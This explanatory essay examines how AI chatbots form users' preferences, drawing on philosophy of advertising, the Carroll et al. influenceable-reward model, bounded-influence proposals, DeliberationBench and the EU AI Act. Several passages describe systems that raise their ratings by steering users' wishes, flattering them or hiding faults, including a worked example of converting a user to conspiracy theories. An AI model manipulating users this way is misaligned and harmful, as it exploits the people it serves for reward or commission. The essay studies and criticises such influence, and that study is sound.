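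Chatbots often argue for things without being told to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) had an LLM play a person asking five models for everyday information and advice. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. The techniques included logical argument and encouragement, so nearly any helpful answer would count, and the simulation couldn't measure effects on people. It does show that advice and persuasion are hard to separate in what chatbots write.

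Politics is a small part of what people discuss with AI. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 6% touched on politics, policy or social issues in any way, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Ordinary use therefore probably changes most people's political opinions very little, unless they discuss a subject that is new to them.

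Advice on personal decisions may matter more, even if it affects values only briefly. A woman considering a job in another city is likely to consult a chatbot while she is deciding, so temporarily placing more weight on success could affect her choice. The effect on her values may have faded by the evening, but she could already have accepted the job.

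## When is it wrong for an AI to form someone's preferences?

A chatbot that gets someone to care about something new hasn't necessarily wronged them, since parents, teachers and friends do the same. Philosophers disagree about when such influence is wrong. Some consider whether the person approves of the new preference, others how it arose, and others whether the influence was hidden. Economists and philosophers debated many of the same questions about advertising decades ago.

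### Do wants count if the seller created them?

Economists often defend rising production by saying that it satisfies people's wants. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, objected that advertising creates many of those wants, and that a want can't justify production if production created it. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. It would be admirable to find him the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, getting rid of some demons might help him more than buying more goods.

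Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that a want can be important even if it didn't originate with the person who has it. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people learn nearly all the others from those around them. Nobody wanted literature before anyone had produced any, and schools deliberately teach children to like it. If only original wants were important, almost all of culture would be unimportant.

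Hayek is right that a learned want can matter. A need can also be urgent even when people have to be told about it. People urgently need carbon monoxide alarms, but somebody has to tell them so because they can't smell the gas. This example counts against Galbraith, who also argued that wants that depend on advertising can't be very urgent, since a hungry man needs nobody to tell him about food.

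Galbraith's complaint that production satisfies wants it has itself created is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with her car at 7 out of 10. An advert convinces her that it looks shabby, and her rating falls to 4. Buying a new car adds three points and brings her back to 7, but she would have been just as satisfied, and richer, if she had never seen the advert. By contrast, learning to love a novelist might raise her satisfaction from 7 to 9. To judge a created want, we should compare her life with the want and the purchase to her life with neither. But the advert may also have changed the standards she uses to make that comparison.

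Hayek also argued that no producer has the power to determine what people want. Producers try to influence people's wants, but they compete with one another, and people also learn from their neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer did have that power.

### Can a desire from an advert be your own?

Robert Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), defended advertisers against the charge that they violate people's autonomy, their ability to govern their own choices. He imagined seeing a television advert for hair dye and suddenly wanting to be young again. In his view, this desire is his own, wherever it came from, as long as he wants to keep and fulfil it. He thought he fully accepted most of the desires that adverts gave him, since he often bought the same product again without regret.

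Arrington also denied that advertisers control people. He defined controlling someone as intending them to act in a certain way, causing the action through that intention, and intending to supply any necessary condition that is missing. A brainwasher does all this. A car maker usually relies on a wish for power or adventure that buyers already have, so it only influences them. In a note, he conceded that advertisers who intentionally moulded people's basic desires would be controlling them.

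In Strohmaier and Messerli's terms, this concession allows a seller to create derived preferences but not fundamental ones. There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot has created a fundamental preference, so by Arrington's standard the chatbots in the shopping experiments probably controlled nobody. That standard seems too lenient, because a chatbot used investors' existing wish for money to get them to choose a fund that paid less.

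In *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), Roger Crisp took the opposite side. He objected on grounds of autonomy to advertising that links a product to unconscious desires, such as those for power or sex, but not to an advert that tells people about a sale. He argued that many people have a second-order desire, or desire about their desires, not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A desire that an advertiser creates in this way conflicts with that wish, however much the buyer likes the product. Repeat purchases don't show that the buyer accepts the desire, because people who don't know where a desire came from will keep acting on it.

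Crisp tested Arrington's definition of control by imagining an evil genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain. Whenever the genius wants him to dance a jig, the electrodes link dancing to the man's existing desire for power. The man thinks he is dancing because he likes to. The genius is plainly controlling him, but Arrington's definition implies otherwise because the genius didn't create the desire for power.

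The example works, but other parts of Crisp's case are weaker. His most extreme example was a New Jersey cinema that reportedly sold far more ice cream after flashing adverts on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that nobody has replicated the result and that the researcher behind it was accused of falsifying his data. Crisp also suggested that if some people don't mind being manipulated, that is evidence of how deeply they have been manipulated. On that reasoning, nothing people said about their own desires could count against his view.

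### Three tests for a car buyer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her replace her car and says she cares about price and safety. The company behind the chatbot earns a commission from a luxury brand. Over several conversations, the chatbot asks what her colleagues drive and mentions that people judge a professional by her car. She comes to care about status and pays £8,000 more for a car that will impress people.

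Arrington's defence of advertising draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt observed that people can want to have certain desires and motives, and to be different from how they are. On this approach, we ask whether the buyer wants to be someone who cares about status. Her desire for status is fully hers if she is glad of it, but not if she is ashamed of it and wishes it would go away. The test respects her own judgement, but it doesn't depend on how she came to have the desire, so the result would be the same if the chatbot had somehow hypnotised her.

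The philosopher John Christman looks at the history of the desire instead. Aylsworth sets out his three conditions:

- The person didn't resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

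To apply this test, we could show the buyer the full conversations, tell her about the commission and ask whether she would have agreed to the process. Aylsworth thinks few consumers would accept a company's profit as a good reason for manipulating their desires. But the buyer might accept the process if, for example, she has just become an estate agent and is grateful to learn how clients think.

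Influence that bypasses reasoning can also pass the test. Aylsworth describes a smoker who has tried everything and asks a hypnotist to make her quit. If the hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, she may well accept how she lost the desire to smoke. Crisp's view, as Aylsworth reads it, implies that the hypnotist undermined her autonomy, which is hard to believe.

The sponsored-book experiment came close to applying Christman's test. Most people who had turned down a dollar for their book still kept it after the debriefing. But people can want to keep a book and still resent how they came to want it. Crisp made the same point about the cinema audience, who he thought would probably still have craved ice cream after learning of the hidden adverts. A better debriefing would also ask people whether they would have agreed to be persuaded that way.

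Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), worried about preferences that adapt to circumstances without the person noticing, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own desires. If the car buyer decided that status was silly because she couldn't afford an impressive car, her contentment would be poor evidence that a cheap car was best for her.

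The chatbot did nearly the opposite, since it got her to want a more expensive car. But Elster's worry would apply if the chatbot had also narrowed her options, for example by no longer showing her cheap cars because the sponsor doesn't make any. She might then come to care about status because the remaining cars offer it. We could check by showing her the full range again. If her interest in status faded, she had adapted to a selection somebody else made.

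### When the chatbot also shapes the standards

Now suppose the chatbot also spends weeks telling the buyer that ambitious people take care over how others see them. She comes to agree. She approves of her interest in status and, after rereading the old conversations, of those too. She passes Frankfurt's test and probably Christman's. But she is judging the chatbot's work by standards the chatbot gave her. Because of this circularity problem, her approval is weak evidence that the preference is her own.

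Advertising raised this problem before chatbots did. Aylsworth cites Richard Lippke, who argued in 1989 that advertising encourages people to accept a consumer lifestyle as a whole. If it succeeds, we should expect them to approve of the particular desires it gives them. Christman's condition about self-reflection doesn't clearly solve the problem, because the chatbot hasn't stopped the buyer from reflecting. She may reflect more than before, but with different values.

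A driver's approval of caring about status may tell us little if a chatbot shaped the standards she judges it by. Suppose caring about status would suit half of all drivers, meaning it fits the other things they want from life. Drivers with independent standards would usually recognise whether it suits them, but nearly all drivers whose standards the chatbot has shaped would approve, including most of those it doesn't suit.

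| What the chatbot influenced | Approve, if status suits them | Approve, if it doesn't | Chance that status suits a driver who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preference | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The preference and the standards | 95% | 90% | 51% |

Before we ask a driver anything, the chance that status suits her is 50%. Her approval raises it to 80% in the top row (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)) but only to 51% in the bottom row (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)). Her approval in the bottom row is therefore very weak evidence that her new preference is good for her, though the lower figure doesn't mean that the preference is bad for her.

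One reply is to use the standards she had before she met the chatbot. We could ask her beforehand whether she would like to care more about how her car looks to other people, when the chatbot can't have influenced her answer. But this lets her earlier self veto anything she might learn. Someone who finds opera ridiculous and doesn't want to appreciate it might take lessons to please a friend and be grateful for the rest of her life. Earlier standards can also come from questionable influences. Aylsworth says he would welcome an app that manipulated him into exercising, but adds that his wish to exercise might itself come from an unrealistic body image that others forced on him.

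A better reply extends Hayek's argument from wants to standards. Everyone learns standards from other people, so if that made approval worthless, nobody's approval of anything would count. The car buyer has a problem because her preference and the standard she judges it by came from the same source. Her views on thrift and honesty probably came from elsewhere, and she can use them to assess her interest in status. She can also talk to her sister, or to a chatbot whose owner sells nothing. If she still approves after that, her approval means more, because it depends partly on things the seller didn't shape. This reply is weaker for people who discuss most of their lives with a single chatbot, since they may have few independent standards left.

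Researchers could measure how serious the problem is by again randomising the direction of persuasion. One chatbot would argue for caring about status and another against it, and both would also try to change people's standards. If 90% of each group later approved of the attitude they had been given, their approval would carry almost no information. The attitudes might still be good ones. A gifted teacher could perhaps have led the same pupil to love either Austen or Trollope, and the pupil would have benefited either way.

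### Preferences about preferences

In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. The chatbot changed the buyer's preferences when it got her to care about status. To decide whether that change was permissible, they would look to her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change.

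People's meta-preferences about the result of a preference change can differ from those about the method. The buyer might be pleased to have become more interested in status but object to weeks of hints from a company earning commission. Or she might not mind the conversations but still wish she were less vain. Franklin and colleagues think both matter. They favour methods that aren't manipulative, are meant to serve the person's interests and help with the person's own goals. This guidance is sensible, but it can't be used to define manipulation because it already uses the word.

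Franklin and colleagues' best argument for studying meta-preferences is that a popular alternative already relies on one. Many theories say that we serve people's interests by respecting what they would want after calm, fully informed reflection. This standard depends on a meta-preference for calm reflection that not everyone shares, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. The researchers add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a buyer who loves sports cars but faintly wishes she didn't may still be best off with one.

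Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to systems that suggest films or products. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A system that slowly changed this would benefit that researcher, even though it might alter tastes as much as a manipulative system would. Ashton and Franklin are therefore dissatisfied with formal limits on influence that ignore whether the user welcomes the change.

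Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent, much as film ratings warn people about what they will see. The car chatbot could offer to explain why some people care about status, and warn the buyer that she may want to spend more afterwards. But a chatbot often can't predict its effect on a particular person, and the offer would bring status to mind. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could set out to change a person's meta-preferences and then get consent under the new ones, which is the circularity problem again. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how easily an AI could change them.

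### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware" of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The definition explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they don't notice. But most of us would also call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, and people usually notice those. The definition wouldn't cover a chatbot that told the buyer every morning that her old car was an embarrassment, because the pressure would be open.

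In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), Benn and Lazar write that AI systems can shape beliefs, desires and options covertly or openly. Ashton and Franklin side with them against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, and hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about the influence and how it works.

This disagreement affects how much we should expect disclosure to help. If manipulation must be hidden, a chatbot that fully explains what it is doing isn't manipulating anyone, even if people follow it just as often. If it needn't be hidden, much of the wrong may remain after the explanation. In the experiments, labels and warnings reduced the chatbots' influence only modestly, if at all. A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that a "Sponsored" label reveals who is paying but not how the chatbot is making the other books sound dull. That is a fair reply, but it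 means labels of this kind aren't enough on either view.

Other definitions of manipulation fit attribute priming better. The encyclopedia describes Robert Noggle's proposal that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. One way is to make someone pay too much attention to something that matters little to the choice. A chatbot could do this while saying only true things about the car, by bringing the conversation back to status until the buyer gave too little thought to the brakes.

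Michael Klenk emphasises carelessness instead, and argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. On his account, which he restates in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), deliberate influence is manipulative when the method wasn't chosen because it would reveal reasons to the person. The chatbot reveals a reason if it mentions status to show an estate agent how clients may judge her, but the same sentence is manipulative if a company has trained the chatbot to say whatever sells cars.

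Klenk's account of manipulation requires only carelessness, so it avoids the question of whether an AI can intend anything. It would cover the encyclopedia's example of an algorithm that tries out different messages and keeps those that raise sales, although nobody told it to manipulate people. Oddly, it would also count a careless message as manipulative when the message happens to be true and useful. Carelessness is a good reason to distrust a system, but how badly a buyer was treated also depends on what the message did to her.

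### The cost of saying nothing

It would be a mistake for an AI company to try to avoid the whole problem by having its chatbot discuss only what users bring up. Marcia Baron, a philosopher the encyclopedia also discusses, treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong way. The opposite vice is failing to offer useful advice, or failing to stop a drunk friend from driving home. A chatbot that never mentioned crash-test results to a car buyer who hadn't asked would have this opposite vice. Novices would lose most, because they often can't tell what suits them until someone explains a feature, as the CoPref model assumes.

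Other influences would still shape people's preferences if an AI stayed silent. Hayek thought that people without firm habits find out what they want by looking at their neighbours, shop displays and adverts. If the chatbot says nothing about crash tests or status, the buyer will learn what to look for in a car from a showroom instead.

Some defenders of deliberate influence go further, arguing that because every description of a choice pushes people in some direction, choosing the direction isn't manipulative. The encyclopedia rejects this with the analogy of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't help bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention some feature first, but that doesn't entitle its owner to choose the one that earns the largest commission.

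Crisp distinguishes education from brainwashing by noting that a student can accept that she holds a belief because of her education and still think it true, whereas a victim of brainwashing who accepted the real explanation for a belief could no longer hold it. The same test works fairly well for preferences. A hiker can say without embarrassment that she cares about boot width because a chatbot explained blisters to her. The car buyer would find it harder to say that she cares about status because a chatbot's owner was on commission. Because the test relies on what people can accept, it works only if the chatbot hasn't changed what they find acceptable.

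### Scale, privacy and profit

Hayek's defence of advertising depended on competition. He thought that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the example of other people would soon undo the harm. The chatbot experiments isolated a single persuader, so we can't use them to judge how well such correction works in a real market. But if millions of people take advice from the same few models, a person's neighbours may have heard the same arguments, and their example would then reinforce the chatbot's influence instead of correcting it.

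Scale can also cause harm that no single buyer suffers. Benn and Lazar argue that critics of AI influence focus too much on wrongs to individuals and miss effects that are small for each person but large in total. Status is a good example because it depends on what others have. If 1,000 drivers each spend an extra £8,000 to impress one another, they spend £8 million in total and may end up ranked exactly as before. Each driver might still approve of her own purchase. Benn and Lazar think the underlying issue is whether companies have a legitimate claim to this much power over what people do, which individual consent can't settle.

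Private conversation removes another check, which is public scrutiny. Anyone can see a billboard, so rivals can answer it and journalists can point out if it is misleading. A chatbot can give each customer a different argument, which nobody else may ever hear. But customers can question a chatbot, which they can't do with a billboard. They can ask who pays its owner, or what the case is against caring about status. If it answers honestly, a chatbot is in this respect closer to a teacher than to an advert.

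Influence is more suspect when the influencer's pay depends on which preference the person forms. The car chatbot's owner earns its commission only if the buyer chooses the luxury brand, so it has a reason to keep using an argument that sells, even after learning that the argument misleads people. Payment alone doesn't make influence suspect, since teachers and doctors are paid too. A literature teacher, for example, earns the same whether pupils come to love Austen or Trollope.

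Commercial influence can still serve the person influenced. Aylsworth gives the example of language apps that remind users how many days in a row they have practised. The reminders are manipulative and keep people using the product, but he would accept them because they help him study German, which he already wanted to do. The car buyer, by contrast, had asked for help with price and safety, and the chatbot gave her a reason to pay £8,000 more for something else.

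## How can an AI serve preferences that it helps to form?

Developers usually train AI systems to score well on some measure of what users want, such as ratings or clicks. A system that can change what users want can also raise its score by making them easier to please. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one form of this "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while steering those wishes towards its own ends. Researchers have proposed ways to judge or limit such influence, and lawmakers and AI companies have written rules about it. All of these proposals require a difficult choice about whose judgement should count or what to compare the influence with.

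### Satisfied, but not as she wished

A woman asks an AI assistant to help her cook healthier meals. She rates each week out of 10, and the developer has trained the assistant to maximize the total. If it does as she asked, she finds the cooking hard work and gives every week a 6. It could instead spend two weeks telling her that she worries too much about her health. This irritates her, and she gives those weeks a 3. Then she relaxes, orders takeaways and gives every later week a 9.

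| What the assistant does | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–10 | Total by her ratings at the time | Total by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her cook | 6 a week | 6 a week | 60 | 60 |
| Talks her out of it | 3 a week | 9 a week | 78 | 22 |

The last column assumes that she would originally have given a week of takeaways a 2. The two approaches tie after four weeks, at 24 points each, and from the fifth week the assistant scores more by talking her out of her wish. It only needs to have learned in training that this approach earns higher ratings, and it can follow it without lying or intending any harm.

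The example resembles one in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In that example, a user named Alice ends up truly satisfied with an unhealthy diet that would have horrified her at the start. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should have served her original preferences or her later ones.

### A model in which the user changes too

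Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. The standard version uses the same reward function at every step.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world. The same action can therefore have several scores, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, these differences don't affect which policy to choose. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous,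 because the mathematics doesn't determine which scores should count.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one he is shown −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Showing him one at every step gives a running total of −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, while doing nothing scores zero throughout. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

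Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then the best policy for a system that plans far enough ahead is to influence the person. The gain recurs at every step after the change, so it eventually outweighs the one-time loss of reward from causing it.

The same numbers could fit someone who finds opera ridiculous, sits through one performance and loves it from then on. Many people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that we can reverse our judgement of the same mathematical structure when the story attached to it changes, so no formula that uses only the scores can reliably distinguish corruption from education.

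### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Often rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences and still reward influence |
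| Natural shifts | The judgement the user would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with a ban on altering how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, with no regard for later steps | Limits what the system can do and still permits clickbait |
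| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | That of every cognitive state the user could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward makes converting Bob even easier to justify, because the converted Bob also scores the first conspiracy theory at +100, so influence is rewarded from the first step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's finished answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. An answer can win such comparisons because it is flattering or because its faults are hidden.

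The seemingly obvious remedy of judging by the user's initial preferences can trap people in those preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's wishes at the start of treatment. If the patient approves of unhealthy thought patterns at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system judged by someone's initial preferences can also be rewarded for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores every step at −10.

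Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't always help either. A system that considered only the next step would not steer Bob toward conspiracy theories, because his first one scores −100. But it would still show people clickbait, which they enjoy now and resent later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this.

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It permits a policy, *π*, only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

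*EU*_θ(*π*) ≥ *EU*_θ(inaction), for every reachable *θ*

*EU*_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of cognitive state *θ*. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

ParetoUD seems to give sensible answers in two earlier cases. If we consider only the hiker before and after she learns about boot width, both versions of her would rather avoid blisters, so a chatbot is allowed to explain width to her. The car buyer who asked about price and safety would originally have objected to paying £8,000 for status, so a chatbot is not allowed to talk her into it.

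But counting every reachable state gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. If a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible version of him could veto showing the actual Bob good evidence against conspiracy theories. In the original example, the two Bobs disagree so completely that doing nothing is the only option acceptable to both.

These examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows how a person's preferences will change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their point, since the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. They suggest that AI systems might still make acceptable trade-offs without a perfect objective, just as people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

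### Putting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model but treat influence as natural and not necessarily bad. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. However, their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly too strong. Inaction always meets the first condition, because it is as good as itself, but it fails the second whenever another policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none.

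They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits that they call meta-preferences. One limit is that the person, looking back, shouldn't reject how things went. On its own, this would have the same weakness as final reward, because a system could change the person into someone who approves. A second limit, bounded influence, reduces that danger by restricting how much the system may change the person. Another is that the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that the person's preferences depend on.

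The bounded-influence rule compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, *π*, with those under a baseline policy, *π*₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(*E*_π[*θ*ₜ], *E*_π₀[*θ*ₜ])

Here *θ*ₜ stands for the person's preferences at step *t*, *E* is an average over the ways the interaction might go, and *d* is a measure of distance. The rule sets a budget, *B*, for the sum of the differences and a cap, *δ*, on the difference at any one step:

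Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step

Suppose the car buyer's weight on status would stay at 0.10 under the baseline, but rises to 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.34 over four months with the chatbot. The differences from the baseline are 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.24, which add up to 0.56. If the cap on each month's difference is 0.25 and the budget for the total is 0.50, the chatbot stays under the cap every month but exceeds the budget in the fourth.

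Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap. A chatbot that raised her weight on status from 0.10 to 0.34 in a single conversation would also stay under the cap. To limit speed, the cap would have to restrict how much the gap could grow from one step to the next.

The budget has a different drawback. It counts a lasting change again at every step. If we measure monthly, a difference of 0.05 that lasts ten years uses up 6 units, while a difference of 0.24 that lasts two months uses up 0.48. By this measure, giving someone a mild lifelong taste for opera counts as a much greater influence than making her obsessed with status just long enough to buy a car.

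Averaging can also hide influence completely. A chatbot might toss a coin and, depending on the result, persuade someone to raise her support for a policy from 5 to 9 out of 10 or lower it to 1. Her expected support would still be 5, so the formula would show no influence. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes, instead of their averages, would reveal it.

### Who picks the baseline, and who measures the difference?

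Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context. It could be minimal intervention in some settings, or a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. Against that baseline, a chatbot that helped a smoker want to quit would use up its budget even though its influence was beneficial.

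It remains open who should choose the baseline for measuring how much an AI changes its users' preferences. A company has an interest in choosing one that makes its product look harmless, and its previous model would be the most convenient. If the rule let each new version move the weight users place on status by 0.1 relative to the last, five versions could move it by 0.5 without any of them breaking the rule. It would be better if an outside body set the baseline and kept it fixed, or at least published the reasons for any change.

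Once there is a baseline, companies could measure influence by randomly giving some users a plainer chatbot, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla did in their study of basic income, and comparing the two groups' choices some weeks later. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people would act in the same fixed situation. This seems workable, although users with the plainer chatbot may be influenced by friends who use the other one.

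The comparison will miss a new preference if the researchers don't ask about the right attribute. When the hiker began to care about width, her weights went from 0.60 for price and 0.40 for comfort to 0.42 for price, 0.28 for comfort and 0.30 for width. A test that measured only price and comfort would show no difference, because she still trades them off at 3 to 2. If the test included width, the sizes of the three changes would add up to 0.60. A rule meant to limit preference formation therefore needs tests that cover whatever the chatbot brought up, including features its designers never planned for it to discuss.

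### Citizens' discussions as a benchmark

Researchers can compare AI influence with a kind of influence that many people consider legitimate, rather than with no influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this comparison, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and answer the same questions again.

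Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, in conversations that lasted ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was statistically significant both for questions about chatbots and for questions about other policies. People who had talked with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so answering twice or using a chatbot can't alone explain it.

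Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the general political questions, and by 1.30 points for the questions about chatbots. These figures count movement in either direction, so they include some random variation. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although people found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. A company that tracked only user ratings would therefore learn little about how much its model influences people's opinions.

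The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out after those conversations, though not reliably more than among the people who discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas fellow citizens often disagree with them. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

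Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, because people can accept a fair process without agreeing on where opinions should end up. But they compare the results of two processes, and a chatbot could produce the same shifts as a citizens' discussion through flattery or false claims. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanisms may differ and warn against training models to match the polls.

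Researchers should also compare the size of the shifts with those in the polls, because a chatbot can match the pattern without matching the effect. Suppose discussion raises support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points, and a chatbot raises it by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot has raised support for each proposal by one point more than discussion did.

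A chatbot's answers can also differ from the polls for good reasons, such as newer information. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference, especially if it benefits the company that made the model. The benchmark could be useful for this monitoring, but it covers only questions that citizens have already discussed. There are no deliberative polls on boots or on whether to care about status.

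### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower approach and bans only harmful manipulation. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the adopted text, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
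- Its objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people.
- It does this "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- As a result, they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- This causes "significant harm" to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission may revise the guidelines after court rulings or enforcement actions. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it could cover systems that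 learn manipulative methods by trial and error.

There has been little enforcement to learn from. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the enforcement rules. Most of the member states that took part in a consultation saw no need to change the list of banned practices. The Commission said it would monitor addictive design and AI companions, but thought existing law already covered the most harmful cases.

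A law that the EU adopted in July 2026 added two bans to Article 5, but neither deals with persuasion. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the bans take effect on 2 December 2026 and aren't covered by the 2025 guidelines.

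### Does the law overlook preferences?

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that the Act should prohibit distorting people's preferences as well as their behaviour. They were writing about a draft, but the adopted text still refers only to behaviour. They worried that an AI could escape the ban by changing someone's preferences now in a way that doesn't affect her behaviour until much later.

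The article's wording can still cover a delayed decision, because it sets no deadline and includes harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened. If a chatbot makes a woman care about status in spring and she overspends on a car in autumn, her purchase could still count. The difficulty would be proving that the spring conversations caused it, particularly if she bought the car from somebody else.

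The law does miss harm that doesn't involve a decision. The woman mentioned earlier became less satisfied with her car after an advert convinced her that it looked shabby. If a chatbot did the same and she kept the car, she would be worse off without having decided anything.

The case is harder if the car buyer knows the price, the commission and the alternatives, but wants what the chatbot led her to want. Whether the chatbot has impaired her ability to make an informed decision depends on what "informed" means. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman propose that an informed decision should also be free of manipulation and include an understanding of the AI's influence. A court that accepted their definition could apply the law as written to many cases of preference change.

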